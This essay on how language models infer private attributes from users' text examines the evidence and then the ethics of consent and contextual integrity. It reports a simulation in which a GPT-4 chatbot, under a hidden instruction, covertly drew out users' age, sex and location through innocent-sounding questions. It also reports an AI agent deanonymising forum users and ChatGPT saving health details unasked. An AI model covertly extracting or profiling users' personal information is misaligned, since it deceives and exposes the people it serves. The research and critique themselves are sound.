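The best-known early measurements come from Staab and colleagues, who collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and worked out eight attributes of the writers by hand, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer in about 85% of cases, and one of its top three guesses matched in 95%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). The researchers estimated that the models did the job 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost.

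Staab and colleagues did not know the true facts about these people, so the 85% is how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own judgements, counting only attributes they felt quite certain about. The researchers could also use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. The figure shows that the model could match careful human readers, not that it could work out 85% of what there was to know about a person.

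Removing identifying details gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool had removed details such as place names, dates and organisations, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%. The tool worked best where people had stated the attribute almost outright. For the attributes that the researchers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%.

In a simulation, Staab and colleagues also gave a GPT-4 chatbot a hidden instruction to find out its conversation partners' age, sex and place of residence. Other copies of GPT-4 played the partners, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still got 59% of them right by asking innocent-looking questions.

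Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. Each asked GPT-5.2 to describe them under 18 headings from their past conversations, and to separate what they had stated from what it inferred. The participants rated about 72% of the inferences 5 or 6 on a six-point scale of correctness, but only 45% of those about family composition. The version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer reported no stated facts about personality for seven of the 15 users, yet it inferred a personality for all seven, although it could have answered "Not applicable".

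Monteiro and colleagues found something similar with 18 ChatGPT users in the United States, who judged 77% of 215 inferences from their own histories accurate and about 16% inaccurate. Participants picked half of the inferences because they stood out, and the software picked the rest because they seemed sensitive, so the sample was not random.

Self-ratings probably overstate how well models infer personality, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their character as true, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' judgements with scores on a standard personality questionnaire, and the models did much worse. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek judged whether people were outgoing, for example, their answers had almost no relation to the scores. The evidence is therefore stronger for inferring facts,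 such as someone's age or location, than for inferring character.

Models can sometimes also work out who the person is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and the pseudonymous profiles or conversations of users of the technology forum Hacker News or participants in Anthropic's AI-led interviews. The agent identified people with high precision, doing what would take a human investigator hours. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts when a human has reviewed them, but this is less reassuring if a model may still be able to identify the user from the text.

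### Conversations about mental health

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, estimated how much a single conversation about a sensitive subject reveals. They drew 240 profiles from a large US health survey and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4. Real conversations would have been hard to use, because checking the inferences would have required each person's medical and personal details. A licensed psychotherapist helped design the role. Claude was told to talk briefly and casually, treat personal information as private, and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. The simulated users sent an average of about 12 messages each.

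GPT-5.4 then read each transcript, without the profile, and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each. It found enough evidence to guess at about nine attributes per conversation. For those, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Across all 21 attributes, it recovered 33% of the average profile with first guesses, or 41% when any of the three counted. In the conversation that revealed the most, it correctly inferred 15 attributes, including that the user was a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who worked in a hospital, had a child at home, and had been diagnosed with anxiety and depression.

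People in serious distress revealed no more than people in mild distress, and people revealed only slightly more in long conversations than in short ones. Users therefore can't rely on short conversations to protect them, or assume that only people in crisis are at risk.

The study's most striking figures are also its least reliable. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45% of them. But an attribute counted as correct if any of the model's three guesses was right, and one attribute, the level of psychological distress, has only three possible values, so three different guesses always include the right one. The figures also include facts that the simulated users stated outright, so they measure everything a conversation reveals, not only what the model infers. The model's first guess about sexual orientation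 was right 93% of the time, but most people are straight, so always guessing "straight" would also score well.

Wang and colleagues also compared the simulated conversations with real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine attributes on average, but not the same ones. The severity of a person's depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones. Sex was apparent in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones, and age in 47% and 88%. Real users may therefore reveal less about their mental health than the study suggests, but more that would help someone identify them.

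### What ChatGPT remembers

A model can combine remarks from different conversations only if the system keeps them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. These users had used their GDPR right of access to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, which they then donated to research. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of the 80.

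ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching messages for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but that the company has trained it not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet ChatGPT's memory contained health information about 35% of participants. About 28% of all entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in its specially protected categories, such as health and religion. These two figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

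More than half of the entries (52%) described something about the user's mind. Most of these were about desires, such as wanting to make changes in one's life, but others recorded beliefs or feelings. One recorded the user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions. Social media companies mostly infer people's interests from their clicks, whereas ChatGPT can store people's hopes and fears because users put them into words.

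Most of what ChatGPT records about users comes from the first of Monteiro and colleagues' two steps. GPT-4o, as a judge, rated 77% of the entries as statements by the user or close paraphrases of them, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is likely but doesn't follow from the request. Some of the entries rated unsupported may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see.

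Memory poses a real risk of inference even though most entries are faithful records. In the worked example, Alice made both remarks herself, and both were true. Memory keeps them together, so a model can infer at any later time that she has a chronic illness, without storing that conclusion. ChatGPT lets users read and delete their memories. If Alice read hers, she would find an entry about a fever and another about train seats, but nothing about a chronic illness.

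### Can users see it coming?

Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can anticipate these inferences. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) They surveyed 240 adults in the United States in June and July 2025, using 32 short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of artificial online posts whose invented writers have known attributes. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each comment: age, sex, education, income, occupation, relationship status, location or place of birth. In one comment, the writer says that people had more respect for "me driving them around" after the writer turned 30. A model can infer from this that the writer drives a taxi.

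Each participant saw four comments and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers counted an attribute as spotted if the participant chose one of the two "likely" ratings, so someone who picked ratings at random would spot 40% of the inferable attributes. The participants spotted 48%. Only 8% of participants spotted all four, and 14% spotted none. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

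Even the small advantage over chance is doubtful. Random guessers score only 40% because they sometimes choose the neutral middle rating, which never counts as correct. If they guessed only between "likely" and "unlikely", they would score 50%. Participants were better at recognising what a model could not infer, and averaged 0.58 on a second score that also gave credit for this. That is clearly better than either kind of guessing, so people do have some sense of what can be inferred from a text, but it isn't reliable enough to depend on.

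The researchers then told participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent this while keeping its meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites prevented the inference. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded in 50% of cases. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal details, was tested on the comments where it found something to replace. It succeeded in 24% of them when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer wording. This shows that removing explicit identifiers isn't enough, though it isn't a fair test of Rescriber's intended use, since its developers built it to catch those identifiers.

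Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. One participant changed the taxi driver's remark to say that people took the writer more seriously when giving them rides. Rewrites worked better when they removed or generalised the clue, as when someone replaced "MBA" with "degree". Wang and colleagues report that paraphrasing worked 37% of the time and generalising 67%. They calculated these rates from 124 rewrites that they had selected to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so they are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each would work in practice.

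The survey differs from ordinary use in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The comments were about invented people, and participants might think harder about their own secrets. But participants also knew that each comment might reveal something, had a list of eight things to look for, and had no other task. Someone asking a model to write an email has no such warning or list and is thinking about the email.

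Better rewriting tools may help. Dash and colleagues trained models to rephrase questions so that they reveal less about the person asking. For instance, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 questions, GPT-4o judged nearly all the rephrased versions more private, and the answers stayed about as useful. But the test only measured which version attributed less to the user. People who ask how to quit cannabis are still much more likely to use it than people who do not ask, so by Bayes' rule the rephrased question remains strong evidence that the user does, even though her record no longer includes the explicit statement.

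### What this does to understanding

On the standard view of informed consent, Alice must understand everything the company ought to disclose. If this includes the particular conclusions a model may reach, almost no user can validly consent to them. Participants in *Beyond PII* missed about half of the possible inferences even with the text in front of them, and Alice agrees before she has written anything.

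Millum and Bromwich require less. Alice must understand what she is agreeing to, but she doesn't have to foresee every instance, just as Vincent could agree to any medical needle without picturing a large one. She can understand a sentence such as "We may draw conclusions about your health from anything you write." But that sentence may not give her a fair opportunity to grasp what it means, because she will probably think of messages about symptoms, not of a question about train seats. A company could do better by showing new users an ordinary conversation and what its model infers from it.

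Under Dougherty's account, a user needs a rough idea of the major risks, including how likely they are. Alice can't estimate those likelihoods for herself, but a company can estimate them for its users as a group. Wang and colleagues did so for 21 attributes with two commercially available models. A company could run similar tests and tell users, for example, that its model can usually work out from one conversation about their mood whether they have had counselling. A short statement like this would help a user judge the risk more than a list of data categories would.

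Even a good estimate at sign-up would go out of date as Alice kept writing, because each message changes what a model can infer from the others. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that privacy information should appear during the conversation as well as in a one-time agreement. They leave open whether seeing it would change users' behavior.

Alice can validly confide in friends without foreseeing every conclusion they will draw, but that doesn't necessarily make this standard unreasonable for an assistant. She has a lifetime of experience with what people notice, and their faces and replies often show her what they have concluded, which helps her decide what to tell them. An assistant may give no sign of what it has inferred, so she has little chance to learn. This is consistent with the survey, in which people who used chatbots daily were no better at anticipating inferences than people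 who rarely used them.

### When the inference is wrong

False conclusions are a separate problem, which better foresight by users would not solve. In the worked example, 129 people made both remarks, and 49 of them were healthy. A company that treated everyone with a probability of illness above 50% as ill would wrongly label all 49, more than a third of the group. They have no illness to hide, but they could still be harmed by seeming to have one, for example if an insurer or employer saw the label.

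Systems also make errors when they attribute information to the wrong person. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had pasted in a description of a job they were applying for, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another case it attributed someone else's name to the user, and in a third it treated a single request as a lasting habit. Such errors were a common source of discomfort among participants.

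Confidence scores are only a partial safeguard. GPT-5.2 rarely gave high scores to inferences that Seki's participants rated as plainly wrong, but its scores varied widely for inferences they rated as partly right. The overall correlation between its scores and their ratings was a moderate 0.41.

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but Alice can use that right only if she finds out what the company has concluded. She may also have to give up some privacy to correct an error. If the company has wrongly concluded she has a chronic illness, she may have to explain what caused her fevers and why she wanted a seat near the toilets, neither of which she had chosen to tell it.

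## What agreeing to share information does and does not permit

Suppose the company's model correctly infers that Alice has a chronic illness from her returning fever and her question about train seats. She typed both remarks and was happy for the assistant to have them. Whether she also permitted the inference depends on the scope of her consent, which Dougherty defines in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) as the range of actions that a person permits by giving consent.

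### May a listener think about what he is told?

Ordinary life seems to favour the company, since nobody asks permission before drawing a conclusion from what a friend says. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's main example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are dysfunctional. Smith doesn't know about this connection and doesn't want Tom to find out about his kidneys. Yet Tom seems to have done nothing wrong, because he learned both facts legitimately and only drew a conclusion from them.

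Mainz supports the principle partly by analogy with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. If every step towards a conclusion was legitimate, it is hard to see how the conclusion could be illegitimate. Mainz also argues that if Tom's inference violated Smith's rights, having a thought could violate someone's rights, which many philosophers deny. The principle also covers inferences made with computers. In another example, Tim trains a model on public data and learns that owners of certain pickup trucks usually vote Republican. He then hears his neighbour Jones talk proudly about his truck and infers how Jones probably votes.

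Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite side. They begin with Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted people who followed the writer. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity took Radar offline for good after nine days. Rumbold and Wilson accept that people waive their right to privacy over what they knowingly publish. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had held that a person can also waive the right by carelessness, for example by leaving a private picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson deny that anyone can waive it unintentionally. If a writer did not know that others could infer a fact from her posts, and would not have wanted it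 public, they argue that she keeps her right over that fact.

By Rumbold and Wilson's test, Alice has not waived her right to privacy about her illness, because she did not know her question about seats would help reveal it. If the company promised to keep her chats confidential, she has not even made the two remarks public, as Rumbold and Wilson use the word.

Rumbold and Wilson's view fits Tom's case less well. A doctor who hears the word "dialysis" can't help thinking of kidneys, and a right that he not understand what he hears would be strange. But they base the right to privacy on people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves, and recording or spreading a conclusion harms that interest far more than merely reaching it. Mainz's principle is therefore most convincing about reaching conclusions, and Rumbold and Wilson's about what happens to them afterwards.

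The Inference Principle also protects Alice's company less than it first appears to, because it applies only to information obtained legitimately. In a footnote, Mainz considers a version of the case in which Tom asks Smith for the facts knowing what they reveal, and knowing that Smith is unaware of this and would object. Mainz allows that Tom may then have deceived Smith, in which case the principle would not apply. A company that knows what its model can infer, and has the assistant ask Alice friendly questions about her fever, is in much the same position. The comparison is weaker if the assistant only receives what she volunteers.

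Mainz also argues that someone who waives privacy over some information waives it over whatever follows from that information. This argument works only for deductive inferences, although Mainz thinks it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive. In the worked example, Alice's remarks made her illness only 62% likely, so her illness does not follow from them.

### A colleague and a company

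If a colleague heard both remarks and guessed that Alice was ill, she would have no grounds for complaint. One difference between the colleague and the company is scale. He can think hard about only a few people, so most of what Alice says at work goes unexamined, whereas a model can examine everything that every user writes. Scale affects what Alice could reasonably expect when she wrote, and therefore what the company may assume she permitted. This holds even if, as the company could reply, a million inferences wrong nobody when one inference wrongs nobody.

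The colleague will also probably forget the fever by spring. But a company that keeps chats for five years can run them through each new model it builds, so in 2026 Alice would be permitting models built in 2031 to draw inferences from her chats. She couldn't assess that risk even with a perfect description of today's model. Long storage isn't always a problem, though. Her doctor also keeps records for years, and she doesn't mind because she knows what they are for.

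How an inference is used matters most. If the assistant infers that Alice is feverish and suggests a shorter email, it is helping her as she asked. If the company uses the same inference to choose advertisements for her, or sells it to an insurer, it is using her words for a purpose she did not have in mind. A colleague who guessed that she was feverish and told her manager could wrong her in the same way, even if he made the guess innocently.

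### What determines the scope of consent

The philosopher Elise Woodard gives a simple example of consent with unclear scope in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. When someone lets a friend stay in her summer home, it is unclear whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog.

Dougherty considers three answers. On the mental account, the friend may do whatever the host intends to permit. But suppose the host says "Please, bring your dog!" because she thinks the dog is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. She intended to permit only the retriever, yet she has surely permitted the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. The second account requires successful communication, meaning that the host must intend to permit something and the friend must correctly interpret her as doing so. Millum and Bromwich treat the case of Vincent and the biopsy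 needle similarly. Dougherty rejects the second account too, because it also limits the scope of consent to what the host intends.

Dougherty's own answer is the Due Diligence Principle, under which a person's consent covers an action if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending it to. The evidence can include conventions, the setting and what the two people know about each other, but it counts only if both of them, if reasonable, would have to accept it as relevant. It also includes anything the other person had a duty to find out. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be, and someone who is unsure what the consent covers can ask.

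On the mental account, Alice permitted only what she had in mind, which was help with an email and a train journey. Dougherty's principle gives a similar result, but the company can apply it without knowing what she had in mind. Her request is good evidence that the assistant may infer whatever it needs to write the email, such as that she is unwell today. But clicking to accept the terms is poor evidence that she meant to permit a lasting conclusion about chronic illness, because the company knows that few users read the terms or foresee what a model can infer. The company could easily ask her, and it should if the conclusion might reach an employer or insurer, because the stakes would then be high.

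The principle can also count against users. If Alice asks what her messages suggest about her health, she permits the assistant to work it out, even if she has private reservations. And if everyone knew that assistants build health profiles, a user's continued typing would be better evidence of permission than it is now. A company could then widen the scope of its users' consent just by making its profiling well known. Dougherty could answer that a user with no good alternative need not accept her continued typing as evidence of what she wants, but people will disagree about when she can reasonably reject it.

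Woodard objects that the principle is too demanding, because people must weigh conventions, history, personality and stakes, and those in a dispute will rarely agree on the result. This problem is serious for house guests but less so for a company with millions of users, which can survey them about what they think they are permitting. Woodard also suspects that Dougherty confuses what someone has permitted with what another person may blamelessly believe she has permitted. The distinction won't help a company whose surveys show that users do not expect it to make an inference, because it has neither permission nor an excuse for thinking it does.

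### Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that a person's own decision often makes no difference, though we have so far assumed that Alice's does. They wrote about large commercial databases, years before ChatGPT.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that people can't meaningfully consent to a notice that leaves future uses of their data open. Informed consent requires a notice of what the company will do with the data, but much of the value of a large database lies in uses that nobody foresaw when collecting it. For example, an electricity company can explain that a smart meter records usage so that the company can plan supply and advise customers, and people can meaningfully consent to that. Later, the company may work out how many people live in each home, which appliances they own and when they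 go on holiday, and may add data from other firms. Because it can't say in advance what else it might discover, its notice has to leave future uses open.

This argument is more convincing about discoveries than about uses. The company can't predict everything the data would reveal, but it can promise to use the data only for planning supply. It doesn't have to leave other uses open unless it wants the option of adding them later. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept something close to this when they adopt the view of the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill that consent is a limited waiver of rights for a limited purpose.

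Barocas and Nissenbaum also argue that individual consent would be insufficient even if everyone understood the notice and decided rationally. Suppose a minority of a company's customers choose to disclose some trait. The company compares them with its other customers, learns which easily observed signs go with the trait, and applies this rule to everyone who shows the signs, including those who refused to disclose. Once the people who disclosed are a representative sample, another person's refusal makes no difference to how the company treats her, and the company has little reason to seek more people's consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" and conclude that someone must judge whether the treatment itself is legitimate, because individual choices cannot settle it.

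"Tyranny" is a harsh word for the common practice of using what some people disclose to learn about others. Doctors use the results of clinical trials to predict how a disease will develop in patients who refused to take part, and few people would say the participants have wronged those patients. Philosophers call such links between people "privacy dependencies", and Munch and Mainz note in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that some want to expand the right to privacy because of them. But a right that stopped people from disclosing facts about themselves whenever those facts shed light on others would let them say very little about themselves. It is more plausible to object to what a company does to Alice with the rule than to its learning the rule.

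### The Target case

Barocas and Nissenbaum's main example is the American retailer Target. Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, reported that Target's marketers had asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, to identify pregnant customers, because new parents change their shopping habits. Pole began with women who had joined Target's baby-shower registry and given their due dates. They bought more unscented lotion than other shoppers around the start of the second trimester, and more supplements such as zinc and magnesium in the first 20 weeks. Pole found about 25 products whose purchases he could use together to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score. He scored every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

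The story became famous for an anecdote in which a man complained to a Target store near Minneapolis that it had sent his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said his daughter was pregnant.

This anecdote is poorly attested. Duhigg attributes it to an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. When Target was sent a summary of the reporting, it replied that "almost all" of the statements contained inaccurate information, but would not say which. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports that Eric Siegel calls the link between the coupons and Pole's model unsubstantiated. Siegel had invited Pole to describe the project at a conference in 2010 and later told Duhigg about it. Target also began hiding its baby advertisements among offers for things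 like lawn mowers, so a mailing based on the score might not have stood out.

Even if the conversation took place, it is not evidence of how accurate the model was. An essay in the AI Incident Database, *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), points out that coupons sent at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers. Judging the model requires knowing how many women on the list were not pregnant and how many pregnant women it missed, and Target never published either number. The statistician Kaiser Fung suggests that Target mixed its offers because many recipients were not pregnant. The often-repeated figure of an 87% chance of pregnancy comes from an employee's made-up example.

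There is much better evidence for the project itself, because Pole described it in public and spoke to Duhigg as a named source. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument depends only on the method, in which Target used a few customers' disclosures to produce a rule for all the others. But they are too generous to Target when they describe the women in the baby-shower registry as a consenting minority. Those women gave the registry their due dates, which is weak evidence that they meant to help the company detect other people's pregnancies.

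### How little one refusal changes

Suppose that 30% of the people who show some sign have a certain trait, and a company estimates this share from a random sample of *n* people who show the sign and have disclosed whether they have the trait. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for a sample of 100 and about 0.46 points for 10,000, so with the larger sample the estimate will nearly always fall between 29% and 31%. If one of the 10,000 people withdraws, the estimate moves by less than a hundredth of a point. Even if nine in ten withdraw at random, the standard error rises only to about 1.4 points. Someone who shows the sign but refuses to disclose the trait still gets a score of about 30%.

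Barocas and Nissenbaum cite a study of social networks in which researchers could infer several attributes across the network once 20% of users had revealed theirs. That figure is not a general threshold, because learning a simple rule for inferring an attribute depends much more on the number of people in the sample than on their share of the population. From a sample of 10,000 people, a company can learn almost as much about 100 million customers as about one million. An assistant may not need its users' disclosures, because its model has already learned many such rules from text that other people wrote.

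Refusals matter more when the people who refuse differ from those who agree. Suppose 10,000 people show the sign and 3,000 of them have the trait, but only 20% of those 3,000 agree to disclose it, compared with 60% of the other 7,000. The company then hears from 600 people with the trait and 4,200 without it, and estimates the share at 12.5% instead of 30%. The standard error is only about half a point, so the company will be confident in an estimate that is far too low. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would not correct it.

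This gives people who refuse only a little collective power, because the company could pay 400 randomly chosen people to answer. If nearly all of them did, its estimate would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The bias also may not protect anyone, since a company that uses the wrong figure still scores Alice, only less accurately.

### People who never used the assistant

Alice's manager has never opened an account, but his name is in her email. If she adds that he gets angry when people are ill, the assistant has information about his temper too. She can't consent for him, because consent waives only one's own rights. But people may ordinarily talk about their managers, and she wouldn't need his permission to ask a friend for the same advice.

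The same problem arises when an assistant reads messages that other people have sent. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, describes Meta's AI summarising unread chats and Google's AI Inbox turning emails into summaries and task lists. Abhinav Dhall of Monash University points out that only one person in a conversation may have turned on such a feature, or even noticed it. Dana McKay of RMIT University thinks senders should have to consent before a recipient's AI reads their private emails. The lawyer James Patto disagrees and compares the tool to a spam filter, which also scans messages without the senders' consent. Patto thinks consent matters much more when a company uses the emails for something materially different, such as training a model.

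Patto's position is the more workable one. If every sender had to agree, any of them could stop a recipient from using a tool to manage her own inbox, and consent requests would multiply again. But the comparison with spam filters supports only uses that serve the recipient, and, as Dhall notes, an AI system can also extract details and store patterns. Suppose five of the manager's staff each complain about him to the same assistant. Each may do so, but none of them can authorise the company to combine their complaints into a profile of him. He would have no account where he could find the profile or setting he could use to refuse it. Google told Information Age that it does not train its foundation models on personal content from its Gemini features in Gmail. Meta, by contrast, may train on messages that someone in a chat chooses to share with its AI, so one person can make everyone else's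 messages available for training.

Alice can reduce the problem by leaving out her manager's name, though colleagues who read the email could still tell whom she meant. She should be more careful with a secret. If a friend has told her in confidence about a pregnancy, Alice's decision to share it with an assistant does not mean the friend has made it public.

### What refusal still saves

A defender of individual consent can reply to Barocas and Nissenbaum that refusing still keeps a person's own details out of the database. They would not deny this, and in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), a shorter version of their argument, they say that consent still has a role but should not bear the entire burden of protecting privacy.

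Specific facts about a person are worth protecting even when a company can estimate how likely they are. A company that gives Alice a 30% chance of having an illness does not know whether she has been diagnosed, when, or whom she has told. It cannot leak facts it never had or hand them to a court. If it treated everyone with her score as ill, it would be wrong about 70% of them, so a careful company has reason not to.

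A person protects more of her privacy if she can withhold the signs of a trait as well as the trait itself. Target could link purchases to a shopper who used a credit card or a coupon, but it had much less information about her if she paid cash. Similarly, if the company could not connect Alice's two remarks, neither remark alone would raise the probability of illness above 17%. Withholding the signs from an assistant is difficult because they are often what the user needs help with.

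Refusing to share can also reveal information. In the biased sample above, 2,400 of the 5,200 people who refused had the trait, which is 46%. A company that learned the trait's true overall rate from a separate survey could work this out by subtraction, and Alice's refusal would then raise her score from 30% to 46%. Her score would rise only because people with the trait refuse more often than others. If companies made not sharing the default, most people would probably keep that setting whether they were ill or healthy, and companies would learn very little from Alice's silence.

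## Contextual integrity: judging uses of information by their setting

If one person's refusal changes so little, someone has to judge uses of information directly, by some standard. Nissenbaum proposed one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article about surveillance in public. Most people think a woman has a complaint when a data broker records her purchases, even though other shoppers can see the same items in her trolley. Nissenbaum explains this with the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a practice respects privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of its setting.

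A setting is an area of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Nissenbaum does not assume that sharing less is better. Tenants tell landlords about their finances, and lawyers tell clients about their qualifications, without losing privacy. But a friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage breaks a norm, even if he learned them honestly.

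### The five parameters

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: the subject, who is the person the information is about; the sender and the recipient, in the roles they play, such as patient and doctor; the type of information, such as a symptom or a salary; and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass, such as confidentiality.

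When a patient tells her doctor in confidence about a rash, she is both subject and sender, and the norms of health care allow this flow of information. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the information type stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle change, and the norms forbid it.

Leaving out a parameter can hide a change that matters. People sometimes defend street cameras by saying that any passer-by can see the same things. Nissenbaum replies that a pedestrian can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching through a camera. The camera has removed the condition that the flow of information be reciprocal.

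### Consent as one condition among several

Consent is one possible transmission principle, under which information may pass if the subject agrees. Information can also pass in confidence, in exchange for other information, by sale, or because the law requires it. Sometimes someone other than the subject must agree. A parent may have to consent for a child, and American police may need a warrant from a judge. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which a patient can see the notes from her own psychotherapy only if her psychiatrist approves.

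Under notice and choice, the subject's presumed consent can justify almost any flow of information. Under contextual integrity, some flows are appropriate without the subject's consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials. Others are objectionable for reasons that consent does not address. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of Facebook users, many of whom had not agreed. Nissenbaum thinks people were angry about the recipient and its aim of manipulating voters, as well as the missing consent.

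Contextual integrity gives Alice a say in most settings, because the norms there make the subject's consent the transmission principle. If she understands exactly what an advertiser will learn about her illness and still agrees, the company does not wrong her by passing it on. But the practice could be unacceptable anyway, because some norms also protect other people. Secret ballots, for example, prevent voters from proving how they voted, because a voter with proof could sell her vote, or her boss could demand the proof. Health profiles could work similarly. If employers could buy them from willing applicants, an applicant who refused would look as if she had something to hide.

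### When a new practice may break an old norm

Nissenbaum gives established norms only the benefit of the doubt, because a theory that condemned every departure from custom would rule out many useful inventions. An evaluator first describes the new flow of information by its five parameters and finds where it departs from the norm. The departure counts as a violation unless the new practice better serves the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting itself.

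Nissenbaum considers the third ground distinctive of the theory. Debates about medical records usually weigh patients' interest in secrecy against the interests of others, such as employers who want healthy staff. But confidentiality also serves the purposes of medicine. Patients who expect their records to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, since tracing an infection may require doctors to share information the patient would rather keep private.

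A similar argument applies to assistants. Christakis argues that users who don't know whether their chats are confidential either censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses, or wrongly assume they are safe and reveal too much. If an assistant exists to help people think through or write whatever they need to, a practice that makes Alice hide her fever defeats that purpose, even if nobody misuses the information.

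### Alice's email as three flows

Suppose the company stores its conclusion about Alice's chronic illness in a profile and later sells it to a drug advertiser. The table describes each flow by the five parameters and adds a familiar case for comparison.

| | To the assistant | To the stored profile | To an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice, and partly her manager | Alice | Alice |
| Sender | Alice | Nobody; the model infers it | The company |
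| Recipient | The company that runs the assistant | The same company, for as long as it keeps the profile | A business Alice has never dealt with |
| Information type | A fever and a request for sick leave | A probable chronic illness | A probable chronic illness |
| Transmission principle | Alice offers it to get help with an email | Her click on the terms | Sale, under the same click |
| Familiar case | Asking a friend to help with a letter | A doctor's file on a patient | A clinic selling its patient list |

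The first flow is not a problem, since people have long asked others to help them word a difficult letter, even when that means discussing their manager.

The second flow resembles a doctor keeping a file, except that a doctor owes Alice confidentiality. The company would have to justify its profile on Nissenbaum's three grounds. That would be fairly easy if Alice could see the profile and it only helped the assistant give her better answers, but much harder if the profile were hidden and the company were free to use it for anything.

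The third flow fails on all three grounds. It exposes Alice to harm for someone else's profit, takes advantage of her ignorance, and gives every user a reason to hold back.

Companies may not need the third flow. Monteiro and colleagues mention that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations. A company that chooses the advertisements itself can show Alice one for a drug without telling the advertiser anything about her. The information then stays within the company, and the only change in the second column of the table is what the company does with the profile. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can buy a firm to get data it could not have requested. One could instead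 write the use into the transmission principle, for example "only for help with this email". Either way, an account of Alice's case should include use, because most of what she has reason to mind is how the company uses her information.

### An inference has no sender

The entry "nobody" in the second column is a difficulty for the theory. Alice sent a remark about a fever and a question about seats. Her illness is a different type of information, and the company has it although no one sent it.

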